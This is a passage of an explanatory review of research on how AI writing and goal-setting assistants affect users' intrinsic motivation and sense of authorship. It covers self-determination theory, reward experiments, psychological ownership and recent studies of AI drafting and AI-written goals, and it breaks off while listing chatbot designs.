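# Designing AI assistance that preserves users' motivation and sense of authorship

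## What motivation and authorship depend on

AI assistants now draft letters, complete lines of code, comment on essays and suggest goals. People mostly judge them by the quality and speed of the result, but an assistant can also change how willing its user is to keep doing this kind of work and how far they feel that they made the result themselves. Psychologists studied motivation and the sense of authorship long before chatbots existed, and designers of AI assistance have borrowed much of their vocabulary from that research.

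Suppose two people, Ines and Paul, apply for similar jobs with identical cover letters. Ines wrote a rough draft, asked an assistant to tighten the second paragraph, rejected one suggestion and kept two. Paul pasted the job advert into an assistant and sent what came back. An employer couldn't tell the letters apart, and they would get the same score for text quality. But Ines may well start her next letter unaided, whereas Paul will probably have the assistant write his. Ines can also tell an interviewer why the odd phrase in the third paragraph is there.

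That may be sensible of him, since few people write cover letters for fun and Paul may have spent the hour he saved on something he cares about. So it helps to separate the things he might have lost. Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity because it is interesting or satisfying in itself, not for a separate reward. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. For a text or a program, it usually goes with a sense of authorship, the feeling of having made the thing oneself. Whom Paul would publicly name as the author can differ from what he feels.

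### Three needs

The main theory of intrinsic motivation is self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. It places people's reasons for acting on a scale from wholly external pressure to pure interest. For example, one student may read a novel for the grade and another for the story. According to the theory, as *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes it, people have an inborn tendency to explore and master things, but this tendency survives only where their surroundings satisfy three psychological needs. The theory holds that these needs are universal and that people suffer when they go unmet, much as they do without food or water.

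Autonomy is the experience of acting by one's own choice. It does not require working alone. Paul acted autonomously if he pressed the button because he wanted to spend his afternoon that way. An assistant could support autonomy by asking whether the user wants comments or a rewrite, and then doing that. It could frustrate autonomy by rewriting a paragraph when the user only asked for a spelling check. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) lists ways teachers support autonomy. They avoid controlling language, ask for the student's view, give reasons for the material and offer choices that matter, and software can do most of this in text.

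Competence is the experience of being effective and mastering what one does. A hint that lets a programmer find a bug could support it, while a corrected program that appears before they have finished reading the error message could take away the chance to fix it themselves. The same corrected program might be a relief to someone who has been stuck for two hours and begun to feel stupid, so it is hard to say which kinds of help are good or bad without knowing the user's situation.

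Relatedness is the experience of being connected to, and valued by, other people. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, describe it for learners as the sense that another person sees and values their effort. It is the need that software seems least able to meet directly. Vu and colleagues gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and the other with an AI, but the same human wrote the feedback in both. The students liked both tutors, but in interviews they often doubted that an AI could really care about them. Their questionnaire ratings of relatedness leaned the same way, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An assistant might do more for relatedness indirectly, for instance by suggesting that Ines show her draft to a friend in the trade, but it might do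 harm if it replaces the friend who used to read her drafts.

### The puzzle experiments

The theory grew out of a few experiments on money. Around 1970 the dominant school in psychology, behaviourism, explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. It predicted that people would do more of an activity when paid for it, then drift back to their original level once the pay stopped. Deci, then finishing a doctorate, expected them to end up below that level. The psychologist Richard de Charms had argued in 1968 that people want to feel like the "origin" of their actions and dislike feeling like a "pawn". Someone who solves puzzles for fun, and then gets a dollar for each one, may come to see the dollar as their reason for solving them.

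To test this, researchers needed a way to observe interest without asking about it. Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, counted people as intrinsically motivated when they got "no apparent rewards except the activity itself", and devised a measure based on that definition, which psychologists call the free-choice measure.

1. In the first session, students assembled three-dimensional pieces into shapes shown in drawings. Halfway through, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and told each student to carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else. A hidden observer counted the seconds that the student spent on puzzles.
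2. In the second session, at least a day later, one group heard that they would get $1 for each puzzle they solved. The other group worked on the puzzles as before and heard nothing about money.
3. In the third session the experimenter told the paid group that the budget had run out. Nobody now expected any money. The experimenter left the room again, and the observer counted again.

Each student's score was the change in their puzzle time during the break from the first session to the third. Puzzle time fell sharply among the students who had earlier been paid and fell less among the others. With only 24 participants, though, the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

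Deci then tested the idea outside the laboratory, at a college newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks, and then the money stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the other hardly improved. Speed is a doubtful sign of interest, though, since people also hurry to get a job over with. A third experiment used the puzzles again but replaced the money with praise, such as telling students that they had done very well and that many others had not finished. These students kept spending about as much time on the puzzles, while the comparison group spent less. Deci proposed that money felt like control and praise felt like information about one's ability. This distinction also matters for the feedback an assistant gives.

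Ryan and colleagues, who work within the theory, acknowledge that these studies were weak. The samples were tiny, the groups differed before the experiment began, and people may not feel free during a break in the middle of a session, because they may think they should look busy. They think no leading journal would publish the paper today. In 1972, Deci fixed some of these problems by randomly assigning people to conditions and comparing the groups once, in a free period after the work was over. The loss of interest appeared again, but not when people were paid just for turning up, which fits the idea that the harm comes from tying the money to the task.

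Other researchers then found the effect in children's drawing and in toddlers' helping. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some children a "good player award" for drawing, and days later those children drew less in their free time than children who had not been promised one. In 2008 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave some toddlers a toy for picking up things an adult had dropped. Those toddlers later helped less often than toddlers who had received only thanks or no response.

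One weakness of the free-choice measure is that people sometimes keep working on a puzzle because they are putting pressure on themselves, perhaps to prove that they can do it, rather than because it interests them. *Ego-involved persistence* reports three experiments on distinguishing these two motives. Anyone who uses the measure to evaluate an assistant should therefore ask people how interesting they found the work, as well as timing them.

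### How well the effect has held up

Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 such experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They expressed the results as d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. For rewards that people got simply for engaging in the task, d was −0.40, a moderate effect that puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, pooled 142 experiments and found similar figures for behaviour.

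| Reward given for | Time in the free period, 1999 | Time in the free period, 2023 | Self-reported interest, 1999 | Self-reported interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging in the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Completing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | not significant |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | not significant | +0.11 |

In the table, rewards change what people do in a free period more than they change the interest people report. The 2023 analysis found a small gain in reported interest from rewards for doing well. Positive feedback raised both measures (by 0.33 and 0.26).

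A group around Judy Cameron has disputed this reading from the start. Cameron and W. David Pierce pooled about 100 studies in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Cameron and Pierce (1996) replied to critics in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, arguing that the one negative effect arises only in narrow circumstances "that are easily avoided". Eisenberger and Cameron (1996) reached much the same conclusion in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, whose subtitle asked whether the harm was a myth. The 1999 meta-analysis was partly a response to this group. It rechecked their data and reported finding wrong numbers and studies in the wrong categories. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) responded with *Pervasive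 negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, subtitled "The myth continues". Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that this was the group's fourth meta-analysis and seemed to contain the same errors as the first three.

Researchers still dispute how rewards affect later interest in a task. Ryan and colleagues present the debate as settled in their favour, with no significant challenge after 1999, but Cameron's group did publish one. Lehtivuori, who broadly supports Deci, also describes a field without a consensus. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that some rewards reduce later interest under some conditions. They disagree about how common those conditions are, and the answer depends partly on which tasks are averaged. A reward cannot reduce interest that was never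 there, so including dull tasks brings the average harm closer to zero.

The conditions of ordinary work seem to weaken the effect further. When Lehtivuori pooled 35 articles on real workplaces, pay for performance had almost no relation to intrinsic motivation (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The relation was slightly negative (r = −0.10) where employees felt the pay was controlling. By contrast, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all the laboratory studies used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, often with young children.

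### Help is not a reward

The finding that outside rewards undermine motivation does not show that AI assistance does too. The reward experiments varied what people got for solving a puzzle, which left the puzzle as hard and as interesting as before. An assistant solves part of the puzzle for the user, and that part may be tedious or may be the only part worth doing.

The timing also differs, because Deci's claim was about what people do after a reward is removed, whereas a writer usually still has the assistant. Whether Paul would write a letter without it matters a great deal if he is a student meant to be learning to write, and perhaps very little if he never has to write unaided.

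The theory gives some reason to expect that help could do harm. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) extended it from rewards to any event that affects how people start and direct what they do. Such events can promote choice or pressure people towards a particular outcome. An unrequested draft with an accept button might well feel like that kind of pressure. The closest older experiment is probably the one in *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior*, in which people solved puzzles in matched pairs. One member of each pair chose the puzzles and how long to spend on them, and the other had to follow those choices. Both did the same work for the same time, but the choosers ended up more intrinsically motivated. An assistant that decides what its user does next puts the user in the position of the person who couldn't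 choose, although nobody in the experiment got help with the puzzles.

However, Vu and colleagues cite comparisons of classrooms with and without AI tools in which the students who had AI reported more autonomy and competence, with much smaller gains in relatedness. So the claims that AI help undermines intrinsic motivation and that it strengthens it are both hypotheses. Each needs its own experiments, in which researchers vary the help and keep the task the same.

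### How a thing comes to feel like one's own

Research on ownership began with organisations. In 2001, the management scholars Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks set out a theory of why employees come to feel that a machine, a job or a project is theirs even though the company owns it. They proposed three routes to this feeling. Any one of them can produce it, and it tends to be stronger when several work together.

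Interface designers discuss control more often than any other route to ownership. The more people can shape an object, use it and decide what happens to it, the more they feel it is theirs. Ines exercised control when she rejected a suggestion. Paul was just as able to edit his letter but didn't, which suggests that an edit button alone will add little to users' sense of ownership.

Intimate knowledge comes from spending time with something. Ines, for example, knows that her second paragraph was once her first, and why she moved it. Paul could still gain some of this knowledge by reading the letter closely the night before the interview and working out how each sentence fits his own career. The theory predicts that the letter would then begin to feel more like his, even if he never changed a word.

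Investment of oneself includes time, effort and ideas, as well as what a person reveals of their own life and values. It is strongest in things people make, because those things would not exist in that form without them. Of the routes to a sense of authorship, it is the one AI assistance most obviously blocks, since the product is meant to save effort. This leaves designers with a difficult trade-off, but perhaps not a hopeless one, because people can invest more than effort. Ines could let an assistant handle all the punctuation and still include the one story in the letter that only she could tell.

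The theory passes the same test as before only if AI-assisted text feels less like one's own, and there is direct evidence that it does. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach". The suggestions came only on request, one sentence at a time, and the writer could accept or ignore each one. Although writers had plenty of control, their sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email, on a 7-point scale. Some of that gap could come from the type of document, because the text without AI was always an email, and people may feel closer to their emails than to their proposals.

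### Owning without enjoying, enjoying without owning

Motivation and ownership often rise and fall together. The theories suggest this is because someone who chooses what to do and does it well is usually also controlling what they are making, getting to know it and putting effort into it. But a person can feel one without the other, because motivation concerns the activity and ownership concerns its product.

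People can feel ownership of work that doesn't interest them, and interest in a task doesn't guarantee ownership of the result. A manager who spends two weeks writing the rules for travel expenses might be bored from the first day and, in a free-choice period, reach for the magazine at once. Yet she bristles when a colleague rewords a clause, because all three routes to ownership were open to her: she settled every clause, knows which one the sales team will hate, and put two weeks into the work. By contrast, a man might enjoy spending an evening asking a story generator for stranger and stranger plots, and would happily do it again without pay. If a friend praised the prose, though, he would say that he hadn't written it.

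In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people felt less ownership when they used AI, but they also rated their mental workload about 0.9 points lower than without it. Less effort is not the same as more interest, so this does not show that enjoyment and ownership move in opposite directions. It does show that users can find the work easier and still feel less like authors. A product team that asks only whether the tool made writing easier would miss this loss.

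Autonomy and control are particularly easy to confuse because both sound like being in charge. Autonomy concerns whether a person acts by choice, while control, in the theory of ownership, concerns whether that person shaped the thing. Paul can have full autonomy and no control. Nobody pushed him to press the button, and he would defend the decision if asked, but the letter that came back may still feel like someone else's.

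## Deciding which parts of a writing task to leave to the user

Paul had the assistant write his whole letter, but he could have written a rough draft for it to tidy, or asked it for points to make and written the sentences himself. Either way, he would have kept some of the control, knowledge and effort that make a text feel like one's own. Designers can influence which part a user keeps by building an assistant that only suggests ideas, or one that only edits the user's sentences.

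Researchers often describe the parts of writing with a model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. A writer plans by finding ideas, ordering them and setting goals, then "translates" the plan into sentences and reviews the text. Writers often move back and forth between these activities, and someone may discover the point of an essay while fixing its last paragraph. Experiments still mostly treat planning, drafting and revising as separate stages, so that researchers can switch the AI on for one stage and off for the others.

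### What writers want to keep

In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 109 papers on AI writing tools and interviewed 15 writers, including novelists, academics, a poet and a screenwriter. The writers wanted to keep control of whatever they saw as their main contribution and were fairly relaxed about the rest. That contribution was the ideas in writing valued for its content, such as research papers, and the sentences in writing valued for its voice, such as literary fiction. One interviewee was happy for ChatGPT to organise ideas and improve the wording, because the ideas would still be theirs.

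One novelist in the group also wrote research papers and differed in what they would delegate for each. In fiction, the novelist felt most ownership "over sentences themselves" and thought of the ideas as partly borrowed from the surrounding culture. For research papers, which have a rigid form, the novelist was "fine to delegate the vast majority of that process". An assistant that learned this writer's preferences from the papers would badly misjudge which parts of a novel to leave to them.

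Users and AI can also divide the work within a single stage of writing. One hobbyist fantasy writer wanted to write the dialogue and characters' thoughts themselves, but welcomed help describing scenery, which they felt they did poorly. They also let the AI suggest a starting setting so they could get to what they considered the real writing.

The interviewees also left more of the writing to the AI when they were short of time, when little was at stake, and when they doubted their own skill or trusted the AI's. One would hand over almost all the work on a routine email, but for a project they cared about, they would treat the AI as an editor whose changes they could refuse. Whatever the genre, the interviewees wanted suggestions they could turn down and disliked the idea of a tool that inserted or overwrote text directly.

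The tools that researchers build do not always fit these wishes. Reza and colleagues classified 62 systems from the papers, though they relied on a single researcher to do it. Half of the creative writing systems were active co-writers, which produce substantial text for the user to put straight into the work. Reza and colleagues consider this kind of tool the most likely to threaten ownership.

The 15 writers were all under 35 and already used AI tools. In interviews like these, people predict what would bother them, and these writers may have been wrong. In particular, several assumed that a text would still be theirs if they supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the prose. An experiment has since tested a very similar assumption.

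### Help with planning, drafting or revising

In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write a short argumentative essay in three stages (planning, drafting and revising). They compared four groups. One group had no AI. Another had AI help with the outline only. A third wrote an outline unaided, then edited a full AI draft based on it. The last group planned and drafted alone, then got AI suggestions for revising. Afterwards, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine" and estimated how much of the text and of the ideas had come from the AI.

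Help with planning lowered people's sense of ownership slightly, help with revising lowered it somewhat more, and an AI draft lowered it by far the most, by 1.65 points on the rating scale. In *From Planning to Revision*, people who had received a draft credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas. The averages for people who had help with planning or revising were 10% to 24% for text and 11% to 16% for ideas. Even people who had no AI credited it with 2% to 4%, so these estimates are rough.

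The 27% is surprising because the outline was the participant's own. One explanation is that an outline settles much less than it seems to. Suppose someone's outline for an essay on school uniforms reads "cheaper for parents, less bullying, but limits self-expression". A draft still needs a reason why uniforms would reduce bullying, an example, a reply to the point about self-expression and a judgement about which consideration matters most. If the AI writes the draft, it makes those choices. One participant said, "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not." People also find ideas by writing sentences, and they miss that chance when they receive finished prose.

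Another explanation is that people can't easily tell ideas from wording. Participants often struggled to separate the two when the AI had written fluent prose, so they may have credited the AI with their own ideas because it had worded them better. Both explanations are probably partly true. In either case, designers can't make the resulting draft feel like the user's work just by asking the user for an outline first.

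Editing the draft does not seem to fix this. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a blog post that discusses the experiment, people who received an AI draft edited it more than other people edited their own prose. Yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences remained in the final essay.

Gero and colleagues' good result for planning does not show that planning is safe to hand over in general. Participants often ignored the AI's planning suggestions or found that the suggestions repeated ideas they already had, and help that people don't use can hardly make an essay feel less theirs. A planning assistant with better ideas might contribute more to the essay and reduce the writer's sense of ownership more.

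### What the user gives up by drafting alone

The AI drafts also scored highest, averaging 7.27 on a 9-point scale adapted from the marking scheme of IELTS, an English language test. Essays averaged 5.85 with planning help, 5.79 with revision help and 5.69 without AI. Planning and revision help, which preserved ownership best, therefore added less than 0.2 points, compared with almost 1.6 for AI drafting, which reduced ownership most.

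Users therefore give up a lot to keep their sense of ownership, at least for short essays. An older experiment with 453 professionals, which *Write the bad first draft yourself* cites as the best case against its own advice, also supports this. People with access to a chat assistant finished writing tasks in 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher. Someone who needs an adequate summary by noon, and will never look at it again, should probably let the AI draft it.

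However, a better text is not always better for its author. People who wrote their own personal goals, for instance, acted on them more often than people who received better ones from an AI. Paul may also have to explain his letter in an interview.

Gero and colleagues' experiment also had limits relevant to this trade-off. The ownership result comes from a single question. The essays were 200–300 words long, had no clear stakes for their writers, and left little room for personal experience. Writers have more to lose in a longer, more personal piece, and an AI may have more chances to make mistakes.

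### Leading, sharing or approving

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of dividing the work.

| Design | Ideas and outline | Draft and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI produces them, student accepts or rejects | AI produces them, student accepts or rejects |
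| Human Creativity | Student works alone | AI produces them, student accepts or rejects |
| Copilot | Student and AI work together | Student and AI work together |

Hosanagar and Ahn told students in the Human Confirmation group not to contribute any ideas of their own, which is more restrictive than almost any real product. The group is therefore useful for studying what happens when people only approve the AI's work, but it poorly represents how people normally use a chatbot.

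After the second story, students in the Human Creativity and Copilot groups rated the process as more satisfying, flexible and effective than students in the Human Confirmation group did. The Human Confirmation group's average rating for flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, on a 7-point scale, but Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant differences between this change and the changes in the other groups.

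The students also wrote two-page reflections, which a language model sorted by theme and a human coder partly checked. Those who had only approved expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". However, the groups did not clearly differ in explicit complaints about losing authorship or a personal voice. The experiment had no ownership scale, so it is better evidence about satisfaction than about the sense of authorship.

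Four readers rated each story. From the first day to the second, overall quality changed less favourably in the Human Confirmation group than in the Copilot group, by an estimated 0.43 points on a 7-point scale (b = −0.43, P = 0.007). The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity was smaller and could be due to chance (b = −0.27, P = 0.079). The stories that students had only approved lost most in interest and coherence. Students who had written well unaided did particularly badly under Human Confirmation, while weaker writers improved most under all three designs.

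Students in all three groups reported similar total writing times. This is perhaps the most useful result for a designer, because it means that having students only approve ideas saved no time compared with leaving the ideas to them. Students finished the second story in 36% less time than the first, but the unaided story always came first, so some of that gain may have come from practice. Hosanagar and Ahn rightly put more weight on the comparison between groups.

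Human Creativity, in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, is almost the same arrangement that reduced ownership the most in Gero and colleagues' experiment, where the person wrote the outline and the AI wrote the draft. The results look different mainly because the alternatives differ. Gero and colleagues compared the arrangement with groups that wrote their own drafts, while nobody in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment drafted the second story alone. So if an AI is going to write the draft anyway, letting the user settle the ideas first seems clearly better than letting the user only approve the AI's work, but a user who writes the draft keeps more ownership. One student in the Human Creativity group liked how the story stayed "aligned with my vision" but still felt that the AI's draft "just didn't have my voice".

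The two experiments' results on quality also seem to conflict, since the essays were best and the stories worst when AI was used most. The kind of writing may explain this, because a marking scheme for short essays rewards clear structure and fluent English, which language models produce easily, whereas the readers of the stories also judged whether they were interesting. The age of the model matters too, because ChatGPT 3.5 was far behind current models by the time the results appeared in November 2026, and a newer model might write better stories on its own.

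Hosanagar and Ahn expect the quality gap to change as models improve, but they expect the satisfaction gap to last because people want to exercise judgement over what they make. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. A student who admires the AI's story might mind either less or more about having had no part in it.

Another problem may persist even with better models. Of the three groups, Human Confirmation produced the most similar stories and Human Creativity the most varied. The approved stories mixed more genres than the others, so each could look inventive by itself while closely resembling the rest of its group.

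### Who writes first

Letting the user write before the assistant does is the best supported of these choices. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) compared people who wrote alone, people who led the writing while ChatGPT helped, and people who worked from content ChatGPT had generated. Those who started from ChatGPT's content felt less ownership of both essays and stories than either of the other groups did, and they also took less pride in their essays.

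*Between the Spark and the System*, by Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 400 British adults played the part of a journalist. Half wrote a short article themselves and could then have an AI polish it. The other half typed in a title and a few keywords, received an AI draft and edited it as they liked. Average ownership was 5.45 out of 7 among those who wrote first and 3.97 among those who began with the AI's draft. The ownership scale included the statement that the article "felt like a product of my own efforts", so part of the gap may be people accurately reporting who had done the work.

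Zwingmann and colleagues also expected the gap to be wider for an important topic. Some participants wrote about the shortage of teachers in schools and others about pineapple on pizza, but the topic made no significant difference to the effect. This seems to conflict with Reza and colleagues' interviews, in which writers said they cared much more about ownership when the stakes were high. But the typical participant spent only 11 minutes on the whole study, and a serious national problem isn't necessarily a personal one, so the experiment is poor evidence about writing such as a eulogy or a job application.

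Sharma and Mehler (2025), in *Whodunit?*, found a similar result with only 60 people, who wrote a professional email or a story. People felt more ownership, and often more creative and confident, when they began the text themselves. Their willingness to use the tool was about the same either way.

An experiment by Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues comes closer than the evidence above to showing whether starting the text oneself protects motivation. They gave 269 professionals two writing tasks from their own line of work. In the first task, some wrote without AI, some copied and pasted an AI's answer, and some wrote a draft and then refined it with AI. In the second, everyone wrote without AI. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, copying reduced the sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing without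 AI, while people who collaborated with the AI felt about as much ownership as those who wrote without it.

The people who copied nevertheless rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher at first than people who had written by hand. After the second task, their satisfaction was 21% lower. Their confidence and their sense that the work was meaningful had dropped by nearly 10% in the first task and did not recover in the second. Those who had drafted first avoided most of the later fall in satisfaction. A designer who measured enjoyment right after use would have concluded that copying and pasting was the best way to work.

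This experiment took less than half an hour, and ordinary writing may simply have felt tedious after such an easy start. It also did not measure intrinsic motivation as Deci did, because participants had no free period in which they could keep writing or stop. It does suggest that people may find unaided work less satisfying soon after an AI has done all of a similar task.

Interviews give some idea of why the order matters. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool for people who reply to strangers' posts in online mental health communities. It could draft a reply or improve one the user had written. The 15 people who tried it wanted help without giving up authorship. They cared about how much text the AI supplied, but also about whether the message still came from something they meant to say and whether they decided how to say it. Fifteen interviews can't establish cause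 and effect, but they fit the theory of ownership well, since someone who has written even a clumsy reply has already put something of themselves into it and has something to compare the AI's wording with.

In these experiments, whoever writes first usually also writes most, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the order and how much from the amount. The amount surely matters, since a user who writes 500 words and then has the assistant replace every sentence may gain little from having gone first. The user's effort beforehand seems to matter too. Joshi and Vogel (2025) found in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* that people feel more ownership of an AI-written story after writing a longer prompt for it. To separate order from amount, researchers would need to let the AI begin some texts but contribute only a little,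 and let people begin others that the AI then largely rewrites.

### People divide the work differently

Outside experiments, people choose where to use AI. In *Co-Writing with AI*, Bodei, Brumby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 students at UK universities and interviewed 12 postgraduates on a course that permitted AI assistance. Most students used AI for only a few parts of their writing. Some used it early to explore a topic, find sources and plan, mainly because they wanted to learn. Others used it late to draft and polish, because they wanted a better text. Still others used it here and there throughout, mostly to save effort and keep going.

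The survey is correlational, so it can't show that using AI early makes students learn more. Students who already cared about learning may have chosen to use it that way. The descriptions of whole workflows come largely from the 12 interviews. Still, the workflows vary enough that one division of labour is unlikely to suit every user. An assistant could ask what the person wants from the piece of writing before deciding which parts to take on.

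### An allocation for one essay

Suppose Amina, a nurse who works nights, is writing 900 words for her local newspaper on why the council should keep the night bus. She will have to defend the article at a council meeting, and she wants it to be her own work. The article depends mainly on its content, though her experience gives it some personal voice. Her assistant might divide the work as follows.

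1. Amina decides what to argue before the assistant contributes anything. She jots down what she thinks and why, including the night she walked home at 4 a.m. in January. Ideas are what people who write for content most want to keep, and the stories in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment came out more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. Once her notes exist, the assistant can raise objections she has missed.
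2. The assistant looks up passenger numbers and the council's budget, and Amina reads the documents it finds. No experiment described here measured what handing over this step does to ownership. The reason for the choice is practical, since few people take pride in locating a budget report, but she does need to know what is in it when a councillor challenges her.
3. Amina writes the outline, and the assistant comments on gaps or on the order of the points. Gero and colleagues found only a small loss of ownership from help at this stage. The loss might be larger if she adopted most of its suggestions, so comments seem safer than a finished outline.
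4. Amina writes the whole first draft, however clumsy it is. The evidence is strongest here, because AI drafts reduced ownership in one experiment after another, even when they followed the writer's own outline. Three bullet points don't count as a draft, since the assistant would then have to write nearly everything. If she gets stuck on the paragraph explaining how the council funds its buses, she could let the assistant write that one, much as the fantasy writer handed over the scenery.
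5. The assistant suggests revisions one sentence at a time, and Amina accepts or refuses each. It adds no claims or examples. Help with revising costs some ownership and improved the essays in Gero and colleagues' experiment very little, so she could also skip this step, or use it only for sentences that bother her.
6. The assistant corrects spelling and grammar throughout. Amina's meaning and tone survive this, and writers in Reza and colleagues' interviews who guarded other parts of their work were glad to be rid of it.

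A designer can put restrictions like these in the assistant's instructions. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) gives two sets of instructions for ChatGPT that do roughly this. The first limits it to exploring ideas, without drafting complete sentences, and the second limits it to working on sentences, without introducing new ideas. Amina's assistant would switch from something like the first set to something like the second once she had a draft.

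Dividing the work this way means Amina will spend longer on the article than if she had asked for a draft, and the AI's version might well have been smoother. If she cared only about saving the bus, and someone else were going to speak at the meeting, she might reasonably take the AI's draft. If she were writing a short story about the walk home, the assistant could suggest a setting or a twist but should leave her sentences alone, including any grammar she had broken on purpose. When she emails a colleague that evening to swap a shift, the assistant can write the whole email.

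## Helping people set goals they will pursue

An assistant can improve the wording of a personal goal and still leave the user worse off, because the goal is only as useful as what the user does about it. Amina's article, by contrast, can persuade the councillors to save the night bus however she feels about it, because they only have to read it. "Do more exercise" is a poor goal by textbook standards, but if it gets someone out for a walk every Sunday, it is better than a well-designed twelve-week training plan that they drop in the first week.

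People often fail to act on their goals even when no AI is involved. According to *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026), deciding to do something explains less than a third of the variation in whether people do it. Planning helps only sometimes. In online courses, writing a concrete study plan raised completion by about 29% in one experiment, but inviting learners to schedule lectures in advance made no difference in another experiment with 18,043 learners.

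Enjoyment seems to matter too. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach, 2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about their New Year's resolutions over a year, though only 577 stayed to the end. People who enjoyed pursuing their resolution were more likely to keep it. How useful and important they considered it made no clear difference.

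### When an AI writes the goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made any resolutions for 2026. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about where their time and energy had gone in the past year and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. One group then read a short explanation of SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three, each 30 to 50 words long. For the other group, GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals from each person's reflection, and the person retyped them word for word. Both groups therefore typed a similar amount, but the retyping did not equalize how much they thought about the goals.

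The AI's goals scored much higher on the checklist, with an average of 4.69 out of 5 from an AI judge, compared with 3.70 for people's own goals. Human raters found an even wider gap in a sample of 90 goals. But participants' own ratings mostly favoured the goals they had written.

| Rating by the participant (1–7) | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
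| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Self-efficacy (feeling able to achieve the goal) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | not significant |

People thought the AI's goals were easier but felt less able to achieve them. Chi and colleagues had expected people to be at least as confident with the AI's goals, since clear goals tend to look attainable. The wording of the question may have contributed to the lower confidence, because it asked about achieving the goal "in the stated time frame", which the AI had chosen.

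Two weeks later, 332 people returned, in similar proportions from each group. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had taken some action on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them better, although the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines that might have served as reminders.

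Reports of action are stronger evidence than a questionnaire about feelings, but they are still self-reports, and a single small step counted as action. Some people may also have written down goals they were already working on, so they would have had something to report regardless of the wording.

People with more general confidence in their abilities lost less ownership and commitment when the AI wrote their goals. Chi and colleagues estimated that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people with low confidence than for those with high confidence. This is a problem for designers because people who doubt themselves may be the most likely to ask an AI for goals. The gap in ownership between self-written and AI-written goals had narrowed little after two weeks, when the scores were 5.84 and 4.23. Nobody in the experiment edited the AI's goals, chose among them or wrote goals together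 with the AI, so the results can't show how much ownership and commitment a less extreme design would preserve.

### Guidance, suggestions and feedback

An assistant can also help users word their own goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing this with 543 participants in the UK in December 2024. Each participant brought a goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and wrote an if-then plan for it. Such a plan names a situation and what the person will do when it arises ("if I get home from work on Monday, I'll pack my swimming things").

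1. The simplest chatbot explained the rules for good goals and plans in two fixed messages and accepted whatever the person typed.
2. The guidance chatbot used a fixed script to take people through the rules one step at a time.
3. The suggestion chatbot added three examples at each step, which GPT-4o adapted to the person's goal.
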